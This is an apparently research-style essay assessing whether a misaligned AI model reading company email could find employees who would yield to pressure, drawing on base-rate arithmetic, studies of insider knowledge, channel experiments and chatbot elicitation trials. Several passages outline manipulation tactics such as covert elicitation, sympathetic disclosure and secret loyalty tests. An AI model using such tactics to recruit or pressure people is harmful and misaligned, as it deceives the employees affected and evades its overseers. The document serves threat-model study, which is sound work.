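Suppose a model did have a good test for whether someone would yield to a particular kind of pressure, one that catches 80% of the people who would and wrongly flags 10% of those who wouldn't. In a company of 1,000 employees, 20 of whom would yield, the test would flag 16 of the 20, along with 98 of the other 980. Only 14% of the 114 people flagged would actually yield.

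This happens because the base rate is low. Before the test, the odds that a given employee would yield are 1 to 49. The test is eight times as likely to flag someone who would yield as someone who wouldn't (80% against 10%), so a flag raises the odds to 8 to 49. For a flag to raise them to even, the test would have to be 49 times as likely to flag someone who would yield. If it still caught 80% of those people, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1.6% of the others.

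The models in the depression studies were much less accurate than this. The table shows what their error rates would mean for the same 1,000 employees if the models were as good at spotting who would yield as they were at spotting depression.

| Error rates from | Right people caught | Others wrongly flagged | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined test | 80% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
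| Qwen2.5 7B, in Lin | 53% | 11% | 11 | 112 | 9% |
| GPT-4o, in Lho and colleagues | 90% | 46% | 18 | 451 | 4% |
| Mistral 7B, in Lin | 97% | 73% | 19 | 714 | 3% |

The GPT-4o row may understate how well the model would pick out depressed employees. The people it wrongly flagged were psychiatric patients too, and healthy employees might be easier to tell apart from depressed ones. But all three models read text in which people talked about themselves at someone's request, and none had to predict what anyone would do under pressure.

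The base rate also matters in the chatbot experiment. In the version with identical opening messages, half of the users were gullible, and 79% of the harmful replies went to them. If only 2% of users were gullible and the error rates stayed the same, that share would be 7%. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change with the mix of users, because a model that is unsure about a user is less likely to be rewarded for a harmful reply when few users are gullible.

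Someone who needs only one accomplice could start with the name the model rates highest among the 114. His chances would be better than 14% if the model's strongest ratings were also its most accurate. There is some evidence that this happens in a depression model. *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's AUC rises from 0.789 to 0.904 in the cases where it is most confident.

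Lin found that when two fairly accurate raters each picked the tenth of participants with the highest scores, 46% of one rater's picks were missing from the other's list. Keeping only the people on whom at least 80% of the raters agreed raised accuracy from 78% to 86%, but mainly by setting aside the difficult cases. Nearly half of the depressed participants were set aside, compared with about a fifth of the others. The people that a search for vulnerable people is meant to find may therefore be the ones models disagree about most.

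### What a wrong approach costs

A person who receives an improper request can report it. How much that matters depends on what the sender gains from a success and loses from a report. If p is the share of approaches that reach someone who would yield, and q is the chance that anyone else reports the approach, then an approach is worthwhile on average only if

p × gain > (1 − p) × q × loss

If 14% of the people approached are the right ones, as in the imagined test, and half of the wrong ones would report what happened, a success must be worth about three times the damage from a report for the attempts to be worthwhile. Somebody whose plan depends on secrecy may lose everything from one report, including whatever he has already achieved.

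Trying several people in turn doesn't solve the problem. Each approach has a 14% chance of success, a 43% chance of being reported, and a 43% chance of neither. The chance of finding someone who yields before anyone reports the attempt is therefore 14 in 57, or about one in four. For even odds, a third of the people approached would have to be ones who would yield, more than twice the share that the imagined test delivers.

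A mass scammer can ignore nearly all of this. If he sends a million messages and one person in 10,000 pays, he gets 100 payments, and messaging the other 999,900 people costs him almost nothing. When some of them report him, he loses an account or a phone number and replaces it. He also has little need to predict who is gullible, since people identify themselves by replying. Success at mass fraud is therefore poor evidence that anyone, human or machine, can tell in advance who will fall for a scam.

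A covert actor inside a company has 1,000 people to choose from who know each other and share a security team, so one report can put everyone on guard. A misaligned AI model might have even more to lose than a human conspirator, because its developer could respond to a single confirmed report by restricting or retraining every copy of it.

Approaching the wrong person is less risky if the request can pass for ordinary business, because that person then has little to report. But a request that mild also reveals less about the person. An employee who goes along with it has shown that she trusts routine requests. She may still refuse, and report it, when she realises what she is being asked to do.

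## How do human insiders learn whom to trust or pressure, and how often are they right?

An employee looking for a discreet ally has the same problem as a model reading her colleagues' email. Few of them would go along with her, and approaching the wrong one can expose her. But she also has evidence from working with them that nobody wrote down. Whether a model judges them less accurately than she does depends on how good that evidence is and how often she interprets it correctly.

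### Where an insider's knowledge comes from

Insiders learn some of this by seeing people under strain. When the payroll system fails the night before payday, one manager may stay until two in the morning while another blames the trainee. Only the people in the room see who went quiet when the director asked whose mistake it was. A remote team may see some of this in chat, but usually only what people were willing to type.

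An insider learns through gossip about things she didn't see herself. If somebody tells her that the head of sales once read a private message aloud at dinner, she becomes careful around him. She doesn't have to be in the building to hear this, but people have to regard her as one of them before they will tell her. Gossip can also mislead. Kilduff and Krackhardt point out in *Interpersonal Networks in Organizations* that a person's reputation depends partly on how others perceive his relationships, so colleagues may overrate a man because they believe he is close to the boss.

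She also exchanges small favours and confidences. She covers a shift for Omar, and a month later he warns her about a reorganisation. She tells him she is looking at flats in another city, then waits to see whether anyone else asks her about it. She can make these exchanges at a distance too, but they take time, and she needs something to offer in return.

Over the years, an insider sees what happens to people who break trust. If a team leader passes on a complaint to the person it was about, his colleagues may quietly stop telling him things. From cases like this, she learns what a colleague would lose by betraying her, which may predict his behaviour better than his character does. A newcomer would see the conversation stop when the team leader walked in, but wouldn't know why.

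Of these four sources, only watching people under strain depends heavily on physical presence. The other three mainly require time and membership.

### How well employees know who trusts whom

Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, distinguish an office's advice network, which shows whom people ask for help with their work, from its trust network, which shows who shares delicate political information and who backs whom in a crisis. Somebody looking for an ally needs to know the trust network.

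David Krackhardt's best-known study of how well people know their colleagues' relationships, published in 1990, covered a firm of 36 employees that sold and installed information systems. He asked each employee who went to whom for advice and who was friends with whom, including their own relationships, then compared the answers with the actual networks. Employees who knew the advice network better were rated as more powerful by their colleagues, but power ratings were not linked to how well employees knew the friendship network.

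Krackhardt argued that this knowledge is a source of power, but powerful people may also know more because they hear more. The study compares employees with each other, so even the best-informed person in an office could be wrong about most of what goes on there.

Labianca (2013), of the University of Kentucky, gives figures for how accurate people are, and they are low. He scored 39 people on their knowledge of relationships between others in their group, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

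| What people had to know | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Who trusts whom in work matters | 0.18 |
| Who is friends with whom | 0.14 |
| Who distrusts whom in work matters | 0.09 |
| Who dislikes whom | 0.04 |

The best and worst judges of trust differed by only 0.34 in their scores, so even the best must have scored below 0.52. People tend to hide distrust and dislike, which probably explains why those scores are the lowest. The scores leave out each person's own relationships, which she presumably knows better, so she may have a good idea of who trusts her even if she has a poor idea of whom the others trust.

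Kilduff and Krackhardt (2008), in *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power*, describe people's perceptions of social networks as systematically biased, but more accurate in some people than in others. Labianca mentions earlier studies in which people with more formal power were less accurate. Gatton College of Business and Economics' *Do powerful people perceive their social networks more accurately* describes research at a maker of espresso machines, where the managers who perceived the networks accurately were better at their jobs. Both findings can be true, because some managers may perceive networks accurately even if managers in general do so less accurately than their staff.

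If Labianca's figures are typical, a model wouldn't have to be very accurate to match the average employee at judging who trusts whom. It would be harder to match the best-informed person in the office, whom people usually have in mind when they talk about insider knowledge.

### Guessing who will cooperate

An office may trust the wrong person, so a stricter test is whether people can predict what somebody will do. In a 1993 study by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, 99 students predicted better than chance whether others would cooperate with them in a prisoner's dilemma. The students talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, then each played the game with the other two. If both players cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other player nothing, so defecting earned a dollar more whatever the other player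 did. The students knew the game was coming and could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined them with the original and two earlier replications, for a total of 702 participants. In the pooled results, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). The results varied a lot between studies, and one of the three new ones found no ability to predict cooperation. Players also expected more cooperation than they got.

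An odds ratio of 2.19 reflects only a modest ability to tell cooperators from defectors. Suppose 70 out of 100 partners will cooperate, and a player correctly predicts this for three quarters of them. With an odds ratio of 2.19, she will also predict cooperation for about 58% of the 30 defectors. When she predicts that somebody will defect, she is right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for a partner picked at random. When she predicts cooperation, she is right 75% of the time instead of 70%. Overall, she is right 65% of the time, but she would be right 70% of the time if she expected everybody to cooperate.

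Evidence this weak hardly helps identify rare cases. In the company from the previous section, 20 of 1,000 employees would yield to some kind of pressure. If an insider could spot them only as well as this player spots defectors, about 3% of the people she suspected would yield, compared with 2% of all employees.

Even this modest ability may disappear when people don't know they will have anything to predict. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before telling them about the game. Each student could keep $3 or give it to another player, who would receive double. When the students guessed how the others had treated them, they were right 109 times out of 206, compared with the 108 expected by chance. Guessing that everyone had cooperated would have been correct about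 66% of the time.

About 87% of the guesses matched what the guesser had just done to the same person. Students who had kept the money mostly expected the other player to have kept it too. They may have been justifying their own choice or assuming that other people are like themselves. After allowing for this, Manson and colleagues found in one analysis that students were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a questionnaire about callousness and manipulation, perhaps because such people can be charming for ten minutes.

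These experiments offer little evidence on how much an insider's years with her colleagues help her judge them. In a German replication by Jeannette Brosig, participants who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly. In one of the studies by Sparks and colleagues, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance. Both groups were too small to show whether knowing someone helps, and being acquainted with a fellow student is very different from spending fifteen years in the same department.

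People who can predict cooperation can still be exploited. In *Altruists with Green Beards*, Fehr and Fischbacher accept that people predict cooperation better than chance after exchanging promises face to face. But selfish players earned more than those who were willing to cooperate with partners they expected to do the same.

### Why some things are easier to judge

The psychologist David Funder's account of accurate judgement helps explain why people do well at some of these tasks and badly at others. In his account, judging somebody correctly takes four steps: the person does something relevant, the observer is in a position to see it, she notices it, and she draws the right conclusion. A failure at any step can spoil the judgement. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

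By this account, reliability at work is easy to judge because deadlines come every week, colleagues see who misses them, and there is little doubt about what missing one means. Small talk among strangers provides much less evidence. Manson and colleagues think their students had useful cues available but relied on a mistaken idea of what a defector is like, which would be a failure at the last step.

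A 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo found that people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truth. A practised liar may do nothing unusual, and a listener who watches for averted eyes or fidgeting may be picking up nervousness, which honest people show too. But an insider can also compare what somebody tells different people. If Omar tells her that the client cancelled and tells Ben that the client never called, she can find the lie by talking to Ben.

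Whether somebody would give in to pressure is among the hardest things to judge, because the situation may never have come up. A colleague can sit next to Ruth for fifteen years without seeing anyone threaten her or offer her a bribe. If it never happens, neither more time together nor a longer email archive will help. The colleague has to extrapolate from smaller incidents, such as whether Ruth backed down when a manager pressed her to change a figure.

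### How professionals assess a person

An intelligence officer who hopes to recruit a source can't wait years for such moments. Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a gradual process in which officers spot a candidate, assess him and develop a relationship before asking him to spy. In Funder's terms, the months of contact give the candidate more chances to reveal something relevant and the officer more chances to notice it.

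Intelligence officers have traditionally summed up the reasons people agree to spy as money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or other coercion) and ego. Burkett considers this list too simple. He recommends using the psychology of persuasion, including people's tendency to return favours and to say yes to those they like. He bases this on professional experience and research into everyday persuasion. He doesn't count how often officers judged a candidate correctly, and outsiders can't, because the services keep most of their failures secret.

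Known spies are also a misleading sample. If many of them had debts or felt undervalued at work, that may help explain why they spied, but it doesn't make these good warning signs. Far more people have debts than commit espionage, and most of those who would have refused never appear in a case history. An officer who picked candidates by their debts alone would face the same problem of low base rates as a model that flags employees from their email.

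The evidence on rapport, the mutual attention, ease and goodwill that people build by interacting, is somewhat stronger. *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (Alison et al., 2013) analysed recordings of British police interviews with terrorism suspects. Interviewers who were respectful and adapted to the suspect tended to get more useful information, while those who were even slightly hostile tended to get less. The police did not assign suspects to friendly or hostile interviewers at random, so part of the pattern may arise because it is easier to be pleasant to someone who is already talking.

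The study measured how much suspects revealed, and people who reveal more are probably easier to assess. But it didn't test whether interviewers could tell which suspects were trustworthy. Rapport might make that judgement worse, because the interviewer may also come to like the suspect and think too well of him.

### Remembered successes and cheap tests

Long-serving employees often feel sure that they know whom to trust, but their experience may not show how well they judge people. Suppose a woman has confided in ten colleagues and nine kept quiet. She may conclude that she is a good judge of character, but if nine in ten people in her office keep secrets, she would have done as well by choosing at random. She also doesn't learn whether the colleagues she didn't trust would have kept quiet, and she may not find out when someone she did trust betrays her.

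An insider doesn't have to rely on her first impression. Before telling Omar anything that matters, she can tell him something that nobody else knows and that would do little harm if he repeated it, then see whether she hears it from someone else.

A few such tests can be worth more than a long conversation. Suppose three in ten of her colleagues are indiscreet. An indiscreet colleague repeats a given piece of news half the time, and she hears about half of those leaks, so each test exposes him with a chance of one in four. The other seven in ten never repeat anything. If five separate tests produce no leak, the chance that Omar is indiscreet is

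0.3 × 0.75⁵ / (0.3 × 0.75⁵ + 0.7) ≈ 9%

This example and the earlier prisoner's dilemma both start from a base rate of 30%, but in the prisoner's dilemma, a favourable impression after half an hour of talk lowered the chance of defection only to 25%. The insider learns more because she prompts the relevant behaviour instead of hoping it will turn up in conversation. She needs time and a place in the group for this, but she could do most of it by phone. Someone who only reads the office mail can't run such tests and can only look for the results of other people's tests that happened to be recorded.

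Low-stakes tests are weak evidence of whom to trust because little depends on them. Omar may keep quiet about her flat-hunting because it doesn't interest him, but still talk if a manager tells him that his job is at risk. Someone who means to exploit her later also has good reason to pass the early tests. These tests are even worse at predicting who would give in to pressure. An insider usually has to wait for a real crisis, or take the risk of creating one, to learn how someone behaves when the stakes are high.

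## What does a reader of text miss that a person in the room perceives?

A colleague in a tense meeting can see who looks at the floor and hear whose voice tightens, but someone who reads the minutes gets only the words. Psychologists estimate how much the reader misses by showing observers the same behaviour through different channels, such as a transcript, a sound recording or a silent film, and comparing how well they judge it.

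Many of these experiments measure empathic accuracy, which is how well an observer's account of somebody's thoughts and feelings matches that person's own report.

### One conversation through four channels

For *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) filmed pairs of students arguing for eight minutes about the most influential films of the past decade. Whoever got more of their own choices onto the final list won $2. The students then watched the tape, stopped it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote it down. One had thought "Stop going so fast", and another had felt "beaten". The researchers picked 16 of these moments, from six students, and cut a clip of about half a minute leading up to each.

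Another 197 students received the clips as full video, sound alone, a transcript or silent video, and wrote down what the person was thinking or feeling at the end of each clip. Some were told to look for both thoughts and feelings, others for only one. Two coders gave each answer up to 2 points, so a perfect score was 32.

| What observers looked for | Full video | Sound only | Transcript | Silent video |
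|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and feelings | 9.06 | 8.86 | 6.12 | 4.15 |
| Thoughts | 7.29 | 7.11 | 6.41 | 4.70 |
| Feelings | 9.00 | 7.94 | 6.38 | 5.38 |
| Average of all 197 observers | 8.56 | 8.02 | 6.29 | 4.83 |

The researchers shuffled some observers' answers so that they no longer matched the clips, and these answers scored 1.89 on average. In the first row, the transcript adds about 4.2 points to that baseline, the voice another 2.7 and the picture only 0.2. Silent video still scored 2.3 points above the shuffled answers, so faces and gestures do carry information, but most of it seems to have duplicated what observers could already hear.

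The evidence that the voice adds something to the words is stronger than the evidence that words are more informative than silent video. Among the 72 observers who looked for both thoughts and feelings, sound was significantly better than the transcript, but the transcript was not significantly better than silent video. The test used to support the claim about words compared silent video with the other three conditions combined, two of which included the voice. But across all 197 observers, the transcript's advantage over silent video is probably too large to be due to chance.

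Readers of the transcript in the first row scored about a third lower than people who watched the full video. But even the viewers earned only 28% of the available points, so seeing and hearing someone still leaves most of their thoughts hidden. The observers had never met the people they were judging, and a colleague of many years might do better.

The picture mattered more to observers who looked only for feelings. Their scores were about a point higher with full video than with sound alone, though a gap that small could be chance. Observers who looked for both thoughts and feelings seem to have relied on the words even when they had the picture. The clips they found easy on full video were largely the same ones that other observers found easy from the transcript, with a correlation of 0.90 across the 16 clips. The correlation between full video and silent video was only 0.33.

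### Do other experiments agree?

In an earlier experiment by Gesn and Ickes (1999), observers watched or listened to women talking about their real problems in a simulated therapy session. Those who only heard the women were about as accurate as those who also saw them. A third group watched the video with the sound electronically filtered, so that they could hear the tone of voice but not make out the words. This group was only about a third as accurate, according to a summary in *Exploring Emotion Recognition and the Understanding of Others' Unspoken Thoughts and Feelings* (Flykt, Hörlin and colleagues, 2021). Hall and Schmid Mast point out that the filter also distorts the voice and may distract listeners, so tone and expression could be more useful than this result suggests.

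Both experiments scored observers against the thoughts people wrote down after hearing themselves speak on the tape. What people had said could have influenced what they remembered thinking, so an observer who also relied on the words may have been more likely to match their account.

For *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy* (2009), Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner filmed 14 people describing emotional events from their own lives and used clips from 11 of them. The speakers watched their films and moved a slider to show how positive or negative they had felt at each moment. Observers rated the speakers' feelings in the same way, and the researchers correlated the two sets of ratings over each clip. The average correlation was 0.47 for observers with sound and picture, 0.31 with sound alone and 0.21 with the picture alone.

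Sound was again more informative than the picture, but adding the picture to the sound helped much more than it had in the film argument. This fits the results when observers looked only for feelings. The comparison is slightly weaker than it looks because the ratings based on both sound and picture came from the team's previous study. The experiment also included no transcript, so it can't separate the effect of the words from that of the tone of voice.

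How much a face reveals also depends on the person and the topic. In silent video, speakers who had described themselves as emotionally expressive were easier to read than the others when they talked about bad experiences, but not when they talked about good ones. Zaki and colleagues suggest that people smile out of politeness or to hide negative feelings, so a smile is a poor guide to their feelings. Most employees have reasons to look pleasant in front of the boss, so their faces may be harder to read at work than in these videos.

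Being good at recognising expressions doesn't seem to help much either. Flykt and colleagues had 60 students, most of them training for helping professions, tell each other emotional stories face to face. Students who did well on two standard tests of recognising emotions in faces and voices were no better at working out what their partner had been thinking or feeling.

The other person's words are a more dependable guide. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), 326 White American students tried to infer what Middle Eastern men had been thinking during filmed interviews. Guesses that stayed close to what the man was saying tended to be more accurate. So did guesses that matched the students' stereotypes of Middle Eastern men, perhaps because those stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had expected. A stereotype may help with a stranger, but it applies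 equally to every man in the study, so it can't show how one differs from another.

### When the topic gives nothing away

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether observers could tell if two people already knew each other or had just met. All 96 pairs played the same ice-breaker game, in which one person asks something like whether the other would rather fly or be invisible. Half of the pairs were strangers, and the rest were friends, relatives, partners, coworkers or other acquaintances. Because both kinds of pair discussed the same sort of question, their words gave observers little help, and the main clue was how they talked to each other.

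Observers received 20 seconds of each conversation as a transcript, as sound or as video with sound. Around 90 people were assigned to each format, and each person judged about 32 pairs. The researchers also tested AI models from seven companies. They counted a model separately for each format and reasoning setting, which gave 26 entries. Nine of these received text, 12 received sound and five received video.

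| Share of pairs judged correctly | Transcript | Sound | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of the people | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and neither people nor models did reliably better from the transcript. The human result is more certain because it rests on about 3,000 judgements, and the average person's accuracy plausibly lies between 47% and 54%. The best of the nine text models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, was right on 54 of 96 pairs, and it would have needed about 59 to be distinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be as high as 66%.

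Sound helped both people and models. Adding the picture raised the average person's accuracy by another 4.5 points, while the best model scored the same with sound as with video. Among the models tested both ways, the picture raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash by about three points but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by nine and that of Meta's Muse Spark by three. Girard and colleagues conclude that the models make too little use of what they can see. They may well be right, but a test with 96 pairs is probably too small to detect a 4.5-point gain in a single model.

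The 71.9% also came from combining the votes of around 30 people per clip, whereas an insider judging her colleagues is one person. The average person who watched the video was less accurate than the best model. In every channel, the difference between the best model and the majority vote was small enough to be due to chance.

Twenty seconds may be long enough for a fair test, because people can judge a surprising amount from very short samples of behaviour, which psychologists call thin slices. In a 1992 review by Ambady and Rosenthal, judgements based on less than five minutes of behaviour correlated at about 0.39 with outcomes such as how well people did their jobs or got on with each other. A correlation of that size would put about 63% of people on the correct side of the median. Longer samples added little accuracy across the reviewed studies, though a later experiment that varied the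 length found modest gains.

Many of the useful clues in a short stretch of conversation never reach a transcript. In a 1988 study by Montepare and Vega, listeners who heard one side of a phone call could tell better than chance whether the caller was speaking to an intimate male friend or a casual one, and they did so from tone of voice rather than words. A later study found that listeners could still infer the quality of a relationship after researchers had digitally removed the words from the recording. Friends also laugh together more, and long pauses are awkward for strangers but not for friends. A transcript usually omits these cues, though a careful typist could add some of them.

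### Why many models answer "stranger"

The best models were much better at recognising strangers than pairs who knew each other. GPT-4o mini correctly labelled 92% of the strangers but only 21% of the pairs who knew each other. When given the audio recordings, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly labelled 94% of the strangers and 40% of the others. People's accuracy differed much less between the two groups. Their majority vote on the videos was right for 75% of the strangers and 70% of the others.

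To see how this lean affects accuracy, suppose each clip gives an observer an impression of how familiar the two people are with each other. The impression is stronger on average for pairs who know each other, but the two groups overlap. The observer answers "familiar" when the impression passes some threshold, so a threshold that is too high produces too many answers of "stranger". The measure d′ is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, in standard deviations. It shows how well the observer can tell the groups apart, whatever the threshold.

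If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and half of the pairs are strangers, the best possible accuracy is

Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its middle. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a d′ of 1.21 on the sound recordings, so a better threshold would have raised its accuracy from 67% to about 73%. The human majority vote had a d′ of 0.68 and was already close to its best possible accuracy of 63%. The model may therefore have heard more in the recordings than the people did, though the gap could also be luck, given only 96 pairs.

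Other models leaned towards "stranger", but Mistral's text model leaned just as heavily towards "familiar", and its small audio model, Voxtral, answered "familiar" for every clip. The lean therefore doesn't seem to come from the fact that most pairs of people have never met, which should push every model towards "stranger". Girard and colleagues conclude that the lean is a quirk of each model, but they can't explain where it comes from. They also used only one set of instructions for all the models. When models rated depression, small changes in wording moved their thresholds a great deal, and the same might happen here.

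Almost everyone in a small company has met, so this bias would make a model much less accurate there. If nine pairs in ten knew each other, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be right only 45% of the time, while a program that always answered "familiar" would be right 90% of the time. Someone who knew the answer for a few dozen pairs could use them to correct the model's threshold.

### Which case does an office resemble?

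Observers were fairly accurate from words alone when people were talking about the thing the observers had to infer. The women in the therapy session were describing the problem on their minds, and even in the argument about films, many of the students' thoughts were about the argument. In FriendBench, by contrast, a pair of sisters and a pair of strangers might both discuss whether they would rather fly, so their words reveal little about how they know each other.

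Hall and Schmid Mast similarly suggest that observers look to the words first and turn to voice and expression mainly when the words are uninformative or contradict them. They cite a 1977 test by Archer and Akert in which people answered questions about scenes from real life, such as which of two people has authority over the other, and the transcript did not help at all.

The topic may not explain the whole difference, since the experiments also asked about different things, and a passing thought is easier to put into words than the state of a relationship. A cleaner test would show observers the same pairs playing the ice-breaker and chatting freely. In free conversation, strangers tend to ask each other basic questions, such as what they study, while people who know each other draw on shared knowledge, and a transcript would keep both clues.

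Most email between colleagues is about invoices, deadlines and who will attend a meeting. Two people who trust each other and two who don't may write almost the same sentences about an invoice, so in this respect office email resembles FriendBench. But colleagues also choose what to tell whom. If Ruth sends Tom a draft of her resignation letter a month before she tells anyone else, she has shown that she trusts him, even if neither mentions trust. And when Tom writes to a third colleague, "Don't let Greg see this yet", he is saying that he doesn't trust Greg with it, which a model would otherwise have to infer.

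A company's archive therefore probably contains a few revealing messages and a great many that reveal almost nothing. A model should do well on relationships where somebody has confided or complained in writing. For other pairs, it has only their manner to go on, which text preserves badly. This is an extrapolation, because the question in FriendBench was whether two people had met, and people who have shared an office for ten years may still not trust each other. None of these experiments measured trust between colleagues through any channel.

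### Twenty seconds and ten years

Twenty seconds of conversation contains perhaps 50 or 60 words, about as many as a short email. A model with ten years of mail between two people might have thousands of such samples, and weak evidence can add up. As with averaging several models' personality ratings, the gain is smaller if the samples mislead in the same way. If a single message gives a d′ of d, and the errors in any two messages correlate at ρ, then n messages together give

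d′ = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Suppose a model judging a relationship from one message would be right only 54% of the time (d = 0.2). If the errors are uncorrelated across messages, 100 messages raise the accuracy to 84%. If the errors correlate at 0.1, 100 messages raise it to only 62%, and adding more would never bring it to 63%.

Errors repeat when they come from a person's habits. If Priya writes warmly to everyone, each of her messages to Tom suggests a friendship that may not exist, and a thousand messages are no more reliable evidence of it than a few dozen. FriendBench provides weak evidence that misleading pairs are common. Some pairs fooled most people in all three channels, and accuracy varied six to seven times as much between pairs as between observers. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about social intelligence did no better with sound or video. But each pair appeared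 in only one clip, so the study can't show whether the same pair would have been as misleading a week later.

With an archive, a model can correct for such habits by comparing Priya's messages to Tom with her messages to 40 other colleagues. A person in the room would struggle to make that comparison because they hear only a small part of what Priya says to the others.

The archive also keeps the exact words. An insider may remember that a meeting went badly, but her memory fades, and later events may distort it. Suppose Greg's notes to his manager used to begin "As we agreed" and, after a failed audit, begin "As you instructed". Probably nobody in the building noticed the change. A model could find it, date it to the week, and check whether his notes to other people changed at the same time.

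The channel experiments can't show how much these advantages matter, because their observers read short excerpts about people they didn't know and had nothing to compare them with. The transcript scores may also slightly understate what text can convey. Hodges and Kezer note that people find reading a transcript mentally harder than listening, a difficulty that may matter less for a language model. Transcripts also leave out the speaker's voice, which the speaker was relying on to make the meaning clear. Someone writing an email knows that the reader can't hear her, so she may add "only joking" where she would otherwise have laughed. But she can also delete a sharp reply that everyone in a meeting would have heard.

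### Models that listen and watch

A company that records its calls and video meetings can give a model sound and video as well as text, but how much this helps depends heavily on the model. Only three of the 26 entries in FriendBench were individually better than chance, and all three were Google models working from sound or video. OpenAI's GPT Audio gave a usable answer for only 45% of the clips, and a smaller version for 28%. Extended reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose accuracy on sound was 64% without it and 55% with it. The pattern on video was similar, though differences of this size could be chance.

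The team ran its tests in July 2026, when some of the models were already old, including the two OpenAI models that read the transcripts. Stronger models may infer more from the same recordings. For now, Girard and colleagues caution against using such models for consequential judgements about real people, because their accuracy is modest and their biases are large and unpredictable.

Recordings also capture only part of what a person in the room perceives. They leave out conversations at lunch, in the corridor and just after a call ends, when two people may say what they really thought of it. Employees who know the company is recording a meeting have a reason to save franker remarks for these conversations.

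## Can a model win trust or apply pressure through text alone?

A model that only reads a company's mail is limited to what people happened to write. If it can also send messages, it can ask about whatever is missing, confide in people and test them, as an insider does. An insider could do most of this by text, so a model can try it without being in the building.

### Getting people to talk

Elicitation means steering a conversation so that the other person reveals something without being asked for it directly. Staab and colleagues thought it would be unethical to try this on real people, so they simulated it. They gave a GPT-4 chatbot the open task of being an engaging conversation partner and the hidden task of finding out the user's age and sex and where they lived. After each message, the chatbot wrote a private note on what it had inferred so far and used the note to plan its next reply.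 Another copy of GPT-4 played the user, with an invented profile and instructions not to reveal these facts.

In 224 conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. It got 60.3% of locations, 67.9% of sexes and 49.6% of ages. The team describes these results as similar to GPT-4's performance on real Reddit profiles, but they are 26 to 30 points lower on the same three attributes. Some of that gap is expected, because the Reddit users weren't trying to hide anything from a chatbot. But the simulation may have made the task too easy. A copy of GPT-4 playing somebody from Melbourne will tend to mention things that GPT-4 associates with Melbourne, whereas a real resident may talk about something unrelated to the city.

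Two years later, another team did run the experiment on people. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), 502 participants each chatted about any subject they liked with one of 12 chatbots, assigned at random. The researchers told them only afterwards that the study was about disclosure. Each chatbot combined one of three open-weight models with one of four sets of instructions. A benign version just chatted. A direct version asked openly for personal information, and a "user-benefits" version answered the user's question before asking. A reciprocal version also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

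| Version | Personal information obtained | Conversations in which users showed discomfort | Share of the 40 people with confirmed fake details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least | Not given | 7.5% |
| Direct | Most | 33.6% | 40% |
| User-benefits | Most, level with direct | 19% | 42.5% |
| Reciprocal | In between | None reported | 10% |

More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three prying versions of the chatbot disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of those shown a form before the chat that offered a more personalised conversation in return. The form is a weak comparison, though, because people can skip it and go straight to the chat, while the chatbot asks its questions during a conversation they are already having.

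The paper's summary calls the sympathetic approach the most effective, but it obtained less information than blunt questions did. However, people trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the benign one and were no more likely to report lying to it. One user of the direct version wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated", and some users of the two blunter versions gave obviously invented names. Zhan and colleagues confirmed the 40 fakes by checking some of the answers against the participants' records with the recruitment company. The sympathetic chatbot might therefore suit someone who needs a few true answers better than someone who just wants a lot of data.

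Even sympathy didn't work on everyone. A few participants found the chatbot's stories about other people's experiences inauthentic, and one asked why it wanted to know these things when it was "just an AI".

People mostly told the chatbots their age, hobbies and country, then details such as gender and job title. They mentioned health and income less often. An employer already has most of the commonly shared details on file. The trial doesn't show whether a chatbot could get an employee to say which colleague she distrusts, or what she would do if somebody threatened her. The participants were also paid strangers who could close the window and never hear from the chatbot again. An employee may be more careful with a system her company runs, or less careful if she has used it every day for a year without anything going wrong.

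### Typed answers are shorter

People who disclose something to a chatbot may still say much less than they would to a person. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a working paper by Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, participants typed an average of 48 words per question to a chatbot interviewer. In an earlier study that used the same 15 questions, people speaking to human interviewers averaged 166 words per question.

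The two groups in this comparison differed in more than whether they dealt with a chatbot or a human. The people who spoke were 203 Swiss adults in a practice interview meant to prepare them for real job applications, and the researchers counted their words after translating them into English. The people who typed were 130 American students and 88 American workers taking part in a research study, none of whom was applying for a job. Unlike the Americans, the Swiss participants had a reason to rehearse properly and received detailed feedback on their performance.

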